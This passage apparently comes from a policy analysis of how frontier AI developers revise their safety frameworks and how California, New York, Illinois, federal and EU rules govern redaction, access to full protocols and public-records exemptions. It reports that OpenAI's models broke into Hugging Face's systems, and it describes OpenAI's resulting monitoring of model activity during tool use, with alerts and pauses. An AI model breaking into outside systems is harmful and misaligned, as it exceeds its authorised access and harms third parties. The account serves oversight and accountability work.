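Anthropic made that declaration on 10 November in an amended prospectus for its public share offering, based on what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. He followed the company's position by comparing successive versions of the prospectus on the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's website. On 26 October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. The commission keeps every dated version of a prospectus, but SB 53 does not require anyone to do the same for a protocol.

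Anthropic also announced its latest safeguard outside the policy. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model from November until at least January, and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's measures as voluntary actions. If Anthropic shortens the wait, California cannot penalise it for breaking its SB 53 framework unless the company has added the wait to that framework.

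Anthropic may eventually write more formal rules on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised a policy framework on the subject in its October roadmap, a separate document of safety goals. The framework could be advice for governments rather than a rule for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

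OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework rated risk after safeguards and so already let OpenAI release a highly capable model if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Under the new framework, OpenAI rates a model's capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Whether this weakens the framework depends on how strictly OpenAI judges safeguards under each version.

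The clause about rivals is easier to classify as a weakening, because it lets OpenAI lower its standard in response to another company's conduct. OpenAI attached conditions, including a promise to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Ten months later, Anthropic also made its strictest commitments depend on what competitors do. If several developers do this, each can cite the others' weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

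OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer had a threshold for persuasion that could delay a release. The company said it would instead deal with the risk through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations after release.

OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most serious risks and published a list of the main changes. The list did not mention that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models. Outsiders learned of that change only because Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company who knew the old text well, compared the two versions.

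### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Most of the changes in August 2026 were to OpenAI's practice. On 18 August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in an evaluation.

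In OpenAI's new system, automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research systems from the internet and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

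OpenAI gave two reasons for the safeguards: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. It also told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The two explanations are compatible, but the reason for the changes affects how the old rules should be judged. If Astra alone had prompted them, OpenAI could argue that its framework had worked as intended, since it required more care as a model approached a threshold. The attack, however, showed that OpenAI's monitoring had already been too narrow.

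Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, although OpenAI's post promised only to "evolve" it. eWeek asked in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* whether the next version would make the emergency measures permanent requirements. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

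OpenAI described further changes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework. Until it does, outsiders can compare its conduct with a series of blog posts but cannot tell which new measures the company regards as binding.

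### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 by adding reviews of large-scale internal use. The previous version required reviews only before external launches, and the company said it made the change because internal use can be dangerous too. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google announced the revision in a blog post and numbered the new text version 3. The main weakness is that Google can decide when internal use is "large-scale" enough to need a review.

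xAI published a draft protocol in February 2025 that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months, and the Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline in May. The version that followed in August applied to the models xAI was actually releasing and contained the 50 per cent limit on lying. That was a real strengthening on paper, although xAI exempted its coding model from the limit a week later.

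### How good are the change logs?

Anthropic keeps every version of its policy since 2023 on one page, with effective dates. For most of the smaller revisions, it also provides a redline, a copy that marks the changes from the previous version. It promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which is stricter than SB 53, which allows 30 days afterwards. A rule like Anthropic's would have prevented the gap in the March example.

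The most important revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has the least detailed record. Anthropic explained the October 2024 changes one by one in its changelog, but there it described version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to a separate announcement. The policy page also has no marked-up copy showing what changed in version 3.0. Such a copy might be unreadable for a complete rewrite, but Anthropic could have listed each old commitment and what happened to it.

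Anthropic documents its safety goals more carefully. In October 2026, it completed a goal on finding jailbreaks and moved the goal's original wording and target date to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Readers can therefore check whether Anthropic met its original goal or a later, easier one.

Outside trackers fill some of the gaps for other developers. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares successive versions of companies' web pages, follows OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate governance document. It logged a new link to an article about the Hugging Face attack in late August and the link's removal in September. Neither entry identified a change to a safety rule. On 19 August, ConductAtlas also recorded that OpenAI's main safety page no longer featured the April 2025 Preparedness Framework among its resources. Automatic comparison is good at catching unannounced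 edits, but it also flags trivial ones, so someone still has to decide which edits matter.

None of the justifications in Anthropic's changelog cites SB 53, and neither does OpenAI's post of August 2026. Anthropic mentions the law in a footnote to version 3.4, but only to explain that separate compliance documents deal with the statutory definitions. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to the framework they maintain under the law. Because the scaling policy is a separate document, Anthropic can argue that it explains changes to that policy voluntarily. Calvin shares Gallagher's low opinion of the compliance framework and adds that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

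### Changes that no log records

A developer can weaken its safety work without editing its protocol. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Readers cannot resolve the dispute from the framework's text, because the rules could stay the same regardless of how many people applied them.

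A developer can also make its practices stricter without changing the text of its protocol, as OpenAI did with its new monitoring. In either case, an investigator would need staffing records, access logs and test results to know what the company was doing on a given day.

A public log also can't show redacted material. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, but the redactions limited the detail METR could give. A log can record that Anthropic redefined a threshold without including the figures needed to tell whether the change made a difference.

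Anthropic also changed who inside the company can see those figures. Since version 3.4, it must share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular security clearance could read it. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some information was too sensitive to share that widely. The same version requires it to disclose publicly, at a high level, when it has made redactions. This gives outsiders more assurance that they will be told about redactions, but leaves fewer employees able to judge whether the redacted material is important.

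## What may be cut from the published copy, and who can see the full one?

Under SB 53, a developer may cut text from its published protocol if it needs to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. No California authority has an express right to see the cut text. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full copy on request. The federal bill would require a developer that cut anything to send the full copy to an official. Signatories of the EU code already give their full copies to the AI Office.

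### Grounds for redaction

| Law or bill | Test for a cut | Permitted grounds | Notice in the published copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Reasonably necessary" | Public safety; trade secrets; information that is confidential by law | None required |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | "Necessary" | Trade secrets; the developer's cybersecurity; public safety; national security; compliance with law | Character and justification of the cut, as far as the reason for it permits |
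| RAISE Act as first passed | "Necessary" | Public safety; trade secrets; information that is confidential or controlled by law; privacy of employees and customers | None required |
| FRONTIER Act | None stated for protocols | As SB 53, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Character and justification, with no exception |
| EU code | Avoids weakening safeguards or exposing commercial information | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | None required; signatories publish only a summary |

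The California Legislature allowed fewer grounds for redaction in SB 1047 than in SB 53 a year later. The earlier bill did not list cybersecurity or national security, though a developer could often have relied on public safety instead. Details of how a dangerous model's weights were protected would probably have qualified, because anyone who stole the weights could endanger the public.

SB 53's "necessary" sounds stricter than SB 1047's "reasonably necessary", but the difference may be small because courts do not always read "necessary" to mean "indispensable". Under either wording, a developer that can protect a secret by cutting three words should not cut the whole paragraph.

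The New York State Legislature's first list of "appropriate redactions" allowed public-safety redactions only for risks that the developer could reasonably predict. It was also the only state list to protect the privacy of employees and customers. The New York State Senate's amended text, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that list with the grounds in SB 53, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 adopted the same grounds.

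The federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives gives developers the most freedom to cut text from the published copy. Its clause on protocols doesn't require cuts to be necessary, and it lets a developer make them to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety protocol mostly describes such mechanisms, so a developer could try to use this ground to hide almost any part of it. The bill is stricter about the reports of licensed verifiers, where a cut must be "reasonably necessary". It would also let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set standards for the justifications that developers give.

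SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act did not require a notice of cuts, so a developer could have deleted a passage without readers knowing. SB 53 requires the developer to describe the cut and give a reason for it, unless the description would itself reveal what the cut protects. A developer cannot skip the notice merely because it would be awkward to write. New York's rule is identical, but law firms have blurred the exception in their summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) paraphrases the rule as a duty to describe cuts "where possible", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* omits the exception.

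Signatories of the EU code publish a summary of their protocol, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. A planned release date, for example, could be commercially sensitive without meeting the legal test for a trade secret.

### When is something a trade secret?

SB 1047 used the definition in section 3426.1 of California's Civil Code. SB 53 does not define the term, but a court would probably apply the same section. Information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

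- It has economic value because the public, or others who could profit from it, do not generally know it.
- Its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

A scoring method that took a developer a year to build could meet the first condition, because a competitor could use it to avoid the same work. The developer would meet the second by restricting access and requiring confidentiality agreements. If the developer had already described the method at a public conference, the method would no longer be secret.

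New York's first RAISE Act had its own definition of a trade secret, which also excluded information that others could readily work out by proper means. A scoring method that a competitor could reconstruct from the developer's published results would not have qualified. California's definition lacks that condition, although a defendant accused of stealing a trade secret can argue that the information was readily available by proper means.

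A model's failure on a safety test is a trade secret only if secrecy gives it economic value, so a developer cannot redact it as one merely because it is embarrassing. This can be a close question, because trade-secret law can protect the results of failed experiments, which would help competitors avoid the same dead ends. A developer could therefore have a good case for hiding the design of a safeguard that did not work, but a much weaker case for hiding the failure itself.

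The developer itself decides whether information meets the trade-secret test, and nobody has to approve that claim before the developer publishes its protocol. The claim is reviewed only if someone later challenges it.

### Redacting a paragraph

Suppose a developer's full copy contains this invented paragraph:

> Before each release, the Head of Safety Testing runs Test B-4. Graders give up to 40 points for order, 35 for completeness and 25 for clarity. A model crosses the threshold if it raises users' scores by 10 points or more. The company keeps the weights in its Reno data centre, behind a Northlock gateway, and a security team reviews the access log each week. In the latest trial, the safety filter missed 3 per cent of prohibited requests, mostly in documents of more than 200 pages. Ana Ruiz may delay a release by 30 days.

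SB 53 would probably apply to the details as follows:

| Detail | Could the developer cut it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35 and 25 points | Probably | Trade secret, if the company has kept the weighting private and competitors could use it |
| Threshold of 10 points | Probably not | A competitor gains little from it, and readers need it to check the rule |
| Reno; Northlock | Yes | Cybersecurity: both would help an attacker plan a break-in |
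| Weekly review of the log | Doubtful | An attacker learns little from the interval, and readers learn that a check exists |
| 3 per cent missed | Doubtful | The figure is embarrassing but does not show anyone how to get past the filter |
| Documents of more than 200 pages | Yes, until the company fixes the filter | Public safety: the detail points to a weakness |
| Ana Ruiz | Probably not | SB 53 has no general privacy ground; the first RAISE Act had one |

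The published copy could then read:

> Before each release, the Head of Safety Testing runs Test B-4. Graders give up to [cut 1]. A model crosses the threshold if it raises users' scores by 10 points or more. The company keeps the weights in [cut 2], and a security team reviews the access log each week. In the latest trial, the safety filter missed 3 per cent of prohibited requests, mostly in [cut 3]. Ana Ruiz may delay a release by 30 days. Cut 1 is how graders divide the 100 points, withheld as a trade secret because the company developed the weighting itself and restricts access to it. Cut 2 is the location of the weights and the maker of the gateway, withheld for cybersecurity because an attacker could use these details to plan a break-in. Cut 3 is the kind of request that the filter misses most often, withheld for public safety because it would help people get past the filter.

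Under the exception, if even the words "kind of request" in the third notice revealed too much, the developer could write "a detail about the filter's performance" instead. The developer could not use the exception to drop the first notice, because nobody could reconstruct the weighting from that notice.

The published copy would depend on the law. Under SB 1047, the developer could have made the same three cuts without leaving any notice of them, probably citing public safety for the second. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could argue that the 10-point threshold is a risk-prevention mechanism and cut that too. Readers would then know that the company had a test but not what result would stop a release.

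A valid reason for a cut can also stop applying. Once the developer has fixed the filter, publishing the detail about long documents should no longer endanger anyone. SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to restore the passage, but the developer would struggle to justify the same cut in its next edition.

### Do published frameworks contain marked cuts?

The main frameworks from 2025 contain no passages marked as removed: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September. All three predate SB 53's rule on giving notice of redactions, which took effect in January 2026. Anthropic does redact its risk reports, which cover specific models and research results in far more detail than its policy does.

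A published protocol with no marked cuts may still be incomplete, because a developer writes its own framework and can put sensitive details in a separate internal manual from the start. In the example above, it could write "Graders score each plan using an internal guide" and keep the weighting in the guide. With nothing redacted, it would not have to give readers notice, and SB 53's duty to keep redacted information would not cover the guide.

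SB 53 allows this because it requires only a description of the developer's approach. SB 1047's rule on checkable detail would have required developers to put more detail in the protocol and then justify removing any of it from the public version. New York's "in detail" wording may have a similar effect if the state's regulator insists on it.

### Who can see the full copy?

| Law or bill | Public authority | Outside auditor or verifier |
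|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Attorney General, on request | Auditor, as far as the audit requires |
| SB 53 | No express right; Attorney General can use a subpoena | None required |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Attorney General and state homeland security division, on request | None required |
| Amended RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services, if it makes a rule; Attorney General can use a subpoena in some cases | None required |
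| SB 315 (Illinois) | No express right | Auditor, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, whenever a developer makes a cut | Auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier |
| EU code | AI Office, within five business days of completion | Depends on the evaluator's task |

**California.** SB 53 gives no agency an express right to inspect the full framework, but the Attorney General can use his general investigative powers under the state's Government Code to subpoena documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit. The California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta used a subpoena in his investigation of OpenAI in September 2026. Once the state has sued, it can also demand relevant documents through discovery.

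Subpoenas are a slower substitute for access on request. The state can subpoena only material relevant to an investigation, and if the company objects, the state may have to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read every developer's full protocol each year without opening an investigation.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they give the Attorney General information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Such an employee could therefore report that a developer had disguised a weak safeguard as a trade secret. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

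**New York.** The first RAISE Act would have let the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services request the protocol with only the cuts that federal law required. A developer could not have withheld a trade secret from either authority merely because it was valuable.

The amended act has no such right. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the new office in the Department of Financial Services, not the Attorney General, will receive developers' safety and security reports. The act's text is narrower. The office will receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but frameworks only if it decides to require them. A rule requiring them should cover the full copy, because the act allows cuts only in documents that a developer publishes. The Attorney General can also issue subpoenas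 under New York's Executive Law when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.

In Illinois, private auditors will have better access than the state. From 2028, a developer must show its auditor every unredacted version of the documents it publishes under the act. The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General have no matching right. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the developer sends both of them a redacted copy of the audit report. The act allows the developer to keep its redactions even if they request access to the report.

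A developer can also limit auditors' notes, make them read documents on its premises and forbid copying, as long as the purpose is to protect its secrets, security or public safety. These measures reduce the chance of a leak, but limits on notes make it harder for an auditor to compare this year's protocol with last year's. The auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so readers may at least learn about serious restrictions.

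The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would give officials and outsiders the most access of any American proposal covered here. Besides sending the Under Secretary the full copy of any framework they publish with cuts, the very largest developers would have to give their licensed verifier timely access, on request, to staff, computer systems and unredacted records. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time", which is slightly stronger than the bill's wording.

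Developers could impose confidentiality rules on verifiers, but only reasonable ones "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to report any important limit on its access. This is a better safeguard than Illinois's rule, because officials would learn what the verifier could not examine. The Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General could also request the verifier's full report and supporting material.

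The bill is less clear about the annual compliance audits that all large developers would need. One clause gives the two officials access only to a redacted audit report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The published audit report appears to fall under both clauses. Unless Congress resolves this conflict, a developer could withhold the most important passages from the officials.

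**The European Union.** The AI Office gets signatories' frameworks unredacted, while the public may get only a summary. In California, the public gets the document itself, with cuts marked, and officials have no routine access to the cut material.

A developer that has not signed the code, such as Meta, does not have to give the AI Office this copy. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against such companies. Through the AI Office, it can send a formal request for information that states the legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it.

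### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are especially important because the public cannot test a model that a developer uses only inside the company. A developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying California's Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas in New York the regulator must agree to the change.

If a developer finishes an assessment on 2 January and its next quarterly summary is due on 1 April, the office may not learn of the result for 89 days. By then, the developer might have used the model to write software, run experiments or help train its successor. Critical safety incidents have a shorter reporting deadline, but a worrying test result does not count as one.

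The California Legislature did not specify what a summary must contain or how long it must be. It also gave the office no express power to demand the full assessment. The bans on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk should apply to the summaries, so a developer whose assessment found a serious risk could not report that it had found none.

Developers submit the summaries confidentially. The office must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know" and to prevent unauthorised access. For example, an analyst who reviews AI risks would need a summary, but a wildfire planner normally would not.

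It is less clear whether the office may share a summary with other authorities. SB 53 expressly lets it pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that permission does not cover internal-use summaries. A cautious official might conclude that the Attorney General cannot have one, even though only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The need-to-know rule leaves some room for sharing because it does not expressly require the reader to work for the office. New York avoids the problem by letting its regulator send summaries to other government bodies and telling it to consider sending them to the Attorney General.

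A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, so the statute only partly supports Gluck's description of that report as another place where a developer must summarise its assessments of internal use. If the developer never releases the model, the confidential summary may be the only account anyone outside the company receives.

### Who can challenge an excessive cut?

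California's Attorney General can argue that a framework with unjustified cuts is not the "compliant document" that SB 53 requires, and seek a fine. But he cannot easily judge a cut without reading the removed text, so he would first need a subpoena or a tip from an employee. A vague notice may be his only sign that something is wrong, and a developer that wants to avoid attention has little reason to write a clear one.

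A fine would not make the missing text public. For that, the state would need a court order, which SB 53 does not expressly provide for. The Attorney General could seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law by arguing that an unlawful redaction is an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, so a researcher or journalist who just wanted to read the passage would probably have no case.

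New York and Illinois expressly deny private citizens a right to sue under their acts. Gluck's comparison lists injunctions among New York's remedies, but the penalty section of the amended RAISE Act mentions only fines. The original version clearly allowed injunctions, so the state could have asked a court to order an unlawfully deleted passage restored.

In Illinois, the auditor can also check redactions, because it must assess compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which includes the redaction rule. The auditor sees the full text, so it can compare each cut with the stated reason and report any material abuse. SB 1047's auditors would have had a similar role. But in Illinois the developer may also redact the audit report before the public or the state sees it, which weakens the check.

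The FRONTIER Act has the only formal process for disputing a redaction. The Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could object to an excessive redaction in a verifier's report. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, and could read the redacted text in private. This process does not cover frameworks, but the Under Secretary would already have the full copy of any redacted framework. The U.S. Attorney General or a participating state could sue for an injunction and up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that left an unlawful redaction in place for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, which gives it a much stronger reason to correct the document than California's single fine of up to $1 million.

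In the EU, the Commission decides whether a developer has met its obligations. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act, but the Act gives ordinary readers no such right. A complaint about missing text would also be hard to win, because signatories of the code have promised the public only a summary.

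## Which documents are exempt from public-records requests?

Under SB 53, California public-records requests don't cover reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, or reports from the employees who manage those risks. SB 53 has no specific exemption for an unredacted protocol, so if a state official obtained one, the state would have to rely on a general exemption to withhold it. Such an exemption would probably apply to most of the text the developer had redacted. SB 1047, by contrast, exempted the protocol and the audit report but not incident reports.

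### How a company's document becomes requestable

Public-records laws bind public bodies, so a journalist cannot use them to make a private company release a document. But once an agency holds a document, it does not matter who wrote it. The California Public Records Act covers any writing about public business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained", which includes a report that a developer files with the agency.

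A request in California goes through these steps:

1. The journalist describes the record she wants. She does not have to give a reason.
2. The agency has 10 days to decide whether it holds a record that it must disclose, and up to 14 more in unusual circumstances.
3. If the agency refuses, it must identify the exemption it relies on.
4. If an exemption covers only part of the record, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate.
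5. The journalist can ask a court to order disclosure. The judge may read the record in private, and the agency pays the journalist's legal fees if she wins.

Some exemptions cover a whole category of document, while others cover only certain information within a document. SB 53 exempts whole incident reports, so the state can withhold even the date. A trade-secret exemption covers only the secret, so the agency must release the rest of the document.

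In California, an exemption usually allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. Under SB 53, the state does not have to release incident reports, but the law does not expressly forbid the Office of Emergency Services from publishing them. The internal-use summaries have stronger protection because the office must restrict them to staff who need to know.

A public-records request normally does not cover a document that only the company holds, even if officials have a right to see it. In *Anderson-Barker v. Superior Court* (2019), a requester wanted data about impounded vehicles from databases owned by private towing companies. The City of Los Angeles could log in to the databases, but the court held that access alone did not give the city possession or control of the data. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of federal law in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A federal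 agency had funded a diabetes study and was entitled to obtain the raw data, but the data would not become agency records unless the agency obtained them.

These decisions suggest that the Attorney General's right under SB 1047 to read a full protocol would not by itself have made the protocol a public record, but that obtaining a copy would have. An early version of the bill would have given the state many more copies. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 text, developers that could not rule out hazardous capabilities would have had to give their protocols to a new Frontier Model Division. The division would also have published anonymised incident reports.

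### California's reasons for secrecy

California voters added a right of access to government information to the state constitution in 2004. Under Article I, section 3, any later statute that creates an exemption or otherwise limits this right must include findings that demonstrate the interest it protects and the need to protect it. The constitution does not specify how much evidence the findings need. Courts must also interpret limits on the right narrowly.

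The California Legislature wrote in section 8 of SB 1047 that protocols and audit reports should be exempt because they might contain companies' proprietary information or information about models that could threaten public safety.

The California Legislature gave a narrower reason in section 6 of SB 53, finding that the exempt documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not mention proprietary information. The finding fits incident reports well, since a report filed within 15 days might describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. It fits employees' reports less well, because the most obvious reason to protect those is to stop an employer from identifying the person who complained. The exemption also has no end date, although publicity can compromise the response to an incident only while the response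 continues.

| Document held by the state | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | Exempt once disclosed to the Attorney General | No specific exemption |
| Audit report | Exempt once disclosed to the Attorney General | No audit required |
| Incident report | No specific exemption | Exempt |
| Summary of internal-use risk | No such filing | Exempt |
| Annual compliance statement | No specific exemption | No such filing |
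| Employee's report | Officials could publish it in the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous details | Exempt |

The difference partly reflects what each law requires developers to send to the state. SB 53 does not require them to file their full protocols, so its drafters may have seen no need to exempt them. The bill's exemptions cover the documents that officials will routinely receive, as well as incident reports from members of the public, who can use the same reporting system as developers.

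Officials' own emails about an incident are not reports "submitted to" the office, and a court that interprets the exemption narrowly should not treat them as such. The state could still withhold the emails under a general exemption, but it would have to justify doing so.

SB 53 exempts these documents only from the California Public Records Act. The office may send incident reports to the Legislature, which has its own open-records law, and to the federal government, where the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies. A journalist whose request was denied in California could therefore request the same report from a federal agency that had received it, and that agency would need a ground under federal law to refuse.

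From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Anonymising the information may be hard if there are few incidents. If the office reviewed only one in a year and the press had already covered it, readers would probably know which company was involved.

### Could California withhold a full protocol?

If the Attorney General obtains a developer's full protocol, SB 53's exemption should not cover it, because the Legislature did not list the document or make a finding about it. To withhold it, the state would have to use older, more general rules.

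| Ground | What it protects | Would it cover the full protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation records | Records of investigations by the Attorney General and certain other agencies | Very likely, if he obtained the protocol in an investigation |
| Confidentiality of subpoenaed documents | Private business information obtained with an investigative subpoena | Very likely |
| Trade-secret privilege | Trade secrets, unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice | Likely for some passages |
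| Balancing test | Any record, if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure | Likely for security details; uncertain for the rest |
| Information-security exemption | Weaknesses in a public agency's computer systems | No, because the systems belong to the developer |

The first two grounds are the strongest. The California Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that the protection for investigation files continues after the investigation ends. Section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a misdemeanour for an official to reveal confidential business information obtained by subpoena, except for uses such as court testimony. A journalist would therefore have little chance of getting a subpoenaed protocol through a records request.

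The outcome is less certain if a developer sends its full protocol voluntarily, for example to help the Office of Emergency Services plan for an attack. With no subpoena or investigation, the office might have to justify each redaction separately. In the invented paragraph from the previous section, it could use the balancing test to withhold the location of the weights and the trade-secret privilege to withhold how graders divide the 100 points. It would have no good reason to withhold the 10-point threshold, which anyone can read on the developer's website.

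### New York and Illinois

New York's Freedom of Information Law covers information that an agency holds or that someone else holds for it. In *Encore College Bookstores v. Auxiliary Service Corporation* (1995), the state's highest court applied it to a list of course books that a private contractor kept for a public university. But the court let the university withhold the list because a rival bookshop could have used it to compete without paying to compile it.

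The New York State Legislature included no public-records exemption in the RAISE Act as first passed, although two state authorities would have received incident reports and could have requested almost unredacted protocols. They would have had to rely on the general law, which lets agencies withhold:

- trade secrets, and business information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position
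- certain law-enforcement records
- information that could endanger someone's life or safety
- information that could compromise the security of computer systems.

The amended act appears to protect more. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a summary on a legislation-tracking site, describes reports to the new office in the Department of Financial Services as confidential and exempt from public-records requests. A summary is weaker evidence than the statute's wording, and this one does not specify whether "reports" would include a framework that the office required a developer to send. If not, the general law would apply. The office can also make requests unnecessary by requiring developers to publish more. MultiState quotes the act as letting the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements".

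Illinois's SB 315 amended the state's Freedom of Information Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the change only as an exemption for "specified information" related to the new act, and gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. The state's general exemption already protects trade secrets and other business information if the company claims they are confidential and disclosure would cause it competitive harm. Because SB 315 does not give state officials a right to the full framework, requests are more likely to concern incident reports.

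### Federal law after Argus Leader

FOIA's exemption 4 protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, most federal courts treated information that a company had to submit as confidential only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

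The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held, by six votes to three, that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The department withheld the figures, and a grocers' trade association took over the case when the department chose not to appeal against an order to release them.

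A developer could usually meet this test for the redacted parts of its protocol, because it has kept them off its website and can show that it restricts access to them inside the company. It would not have to prove that a competitor could use them, though it might have to in New York.

The exemption still covers only commercial information, and whether an account of an injury or a loss of control is commercial could be disputed. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a federal appeals court treated manufacturers' safety data on artificial eye lenses as commercial, partly because the companies needed the data to win approval for their products. An AI developer needs no such approval, so the comparison is imperfect. Since 2016, agencies withholding information have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, unless another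 law prohibits disclosure. That rule did not apply to the Argus Leader's older request, and it may restore part of the harm test that the Supreme Court removed in that case.

Section 5(r) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would exempt from FOIA the reports of licensed verifiers and the summaries and supporting materials disclosed under the same section. The Department of Commerce would receive incident reports, internal-use summaries and the full copies of redacted frameworks under section 4, which has no such exemption. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on FOIA's exemption 4 or another general ground.

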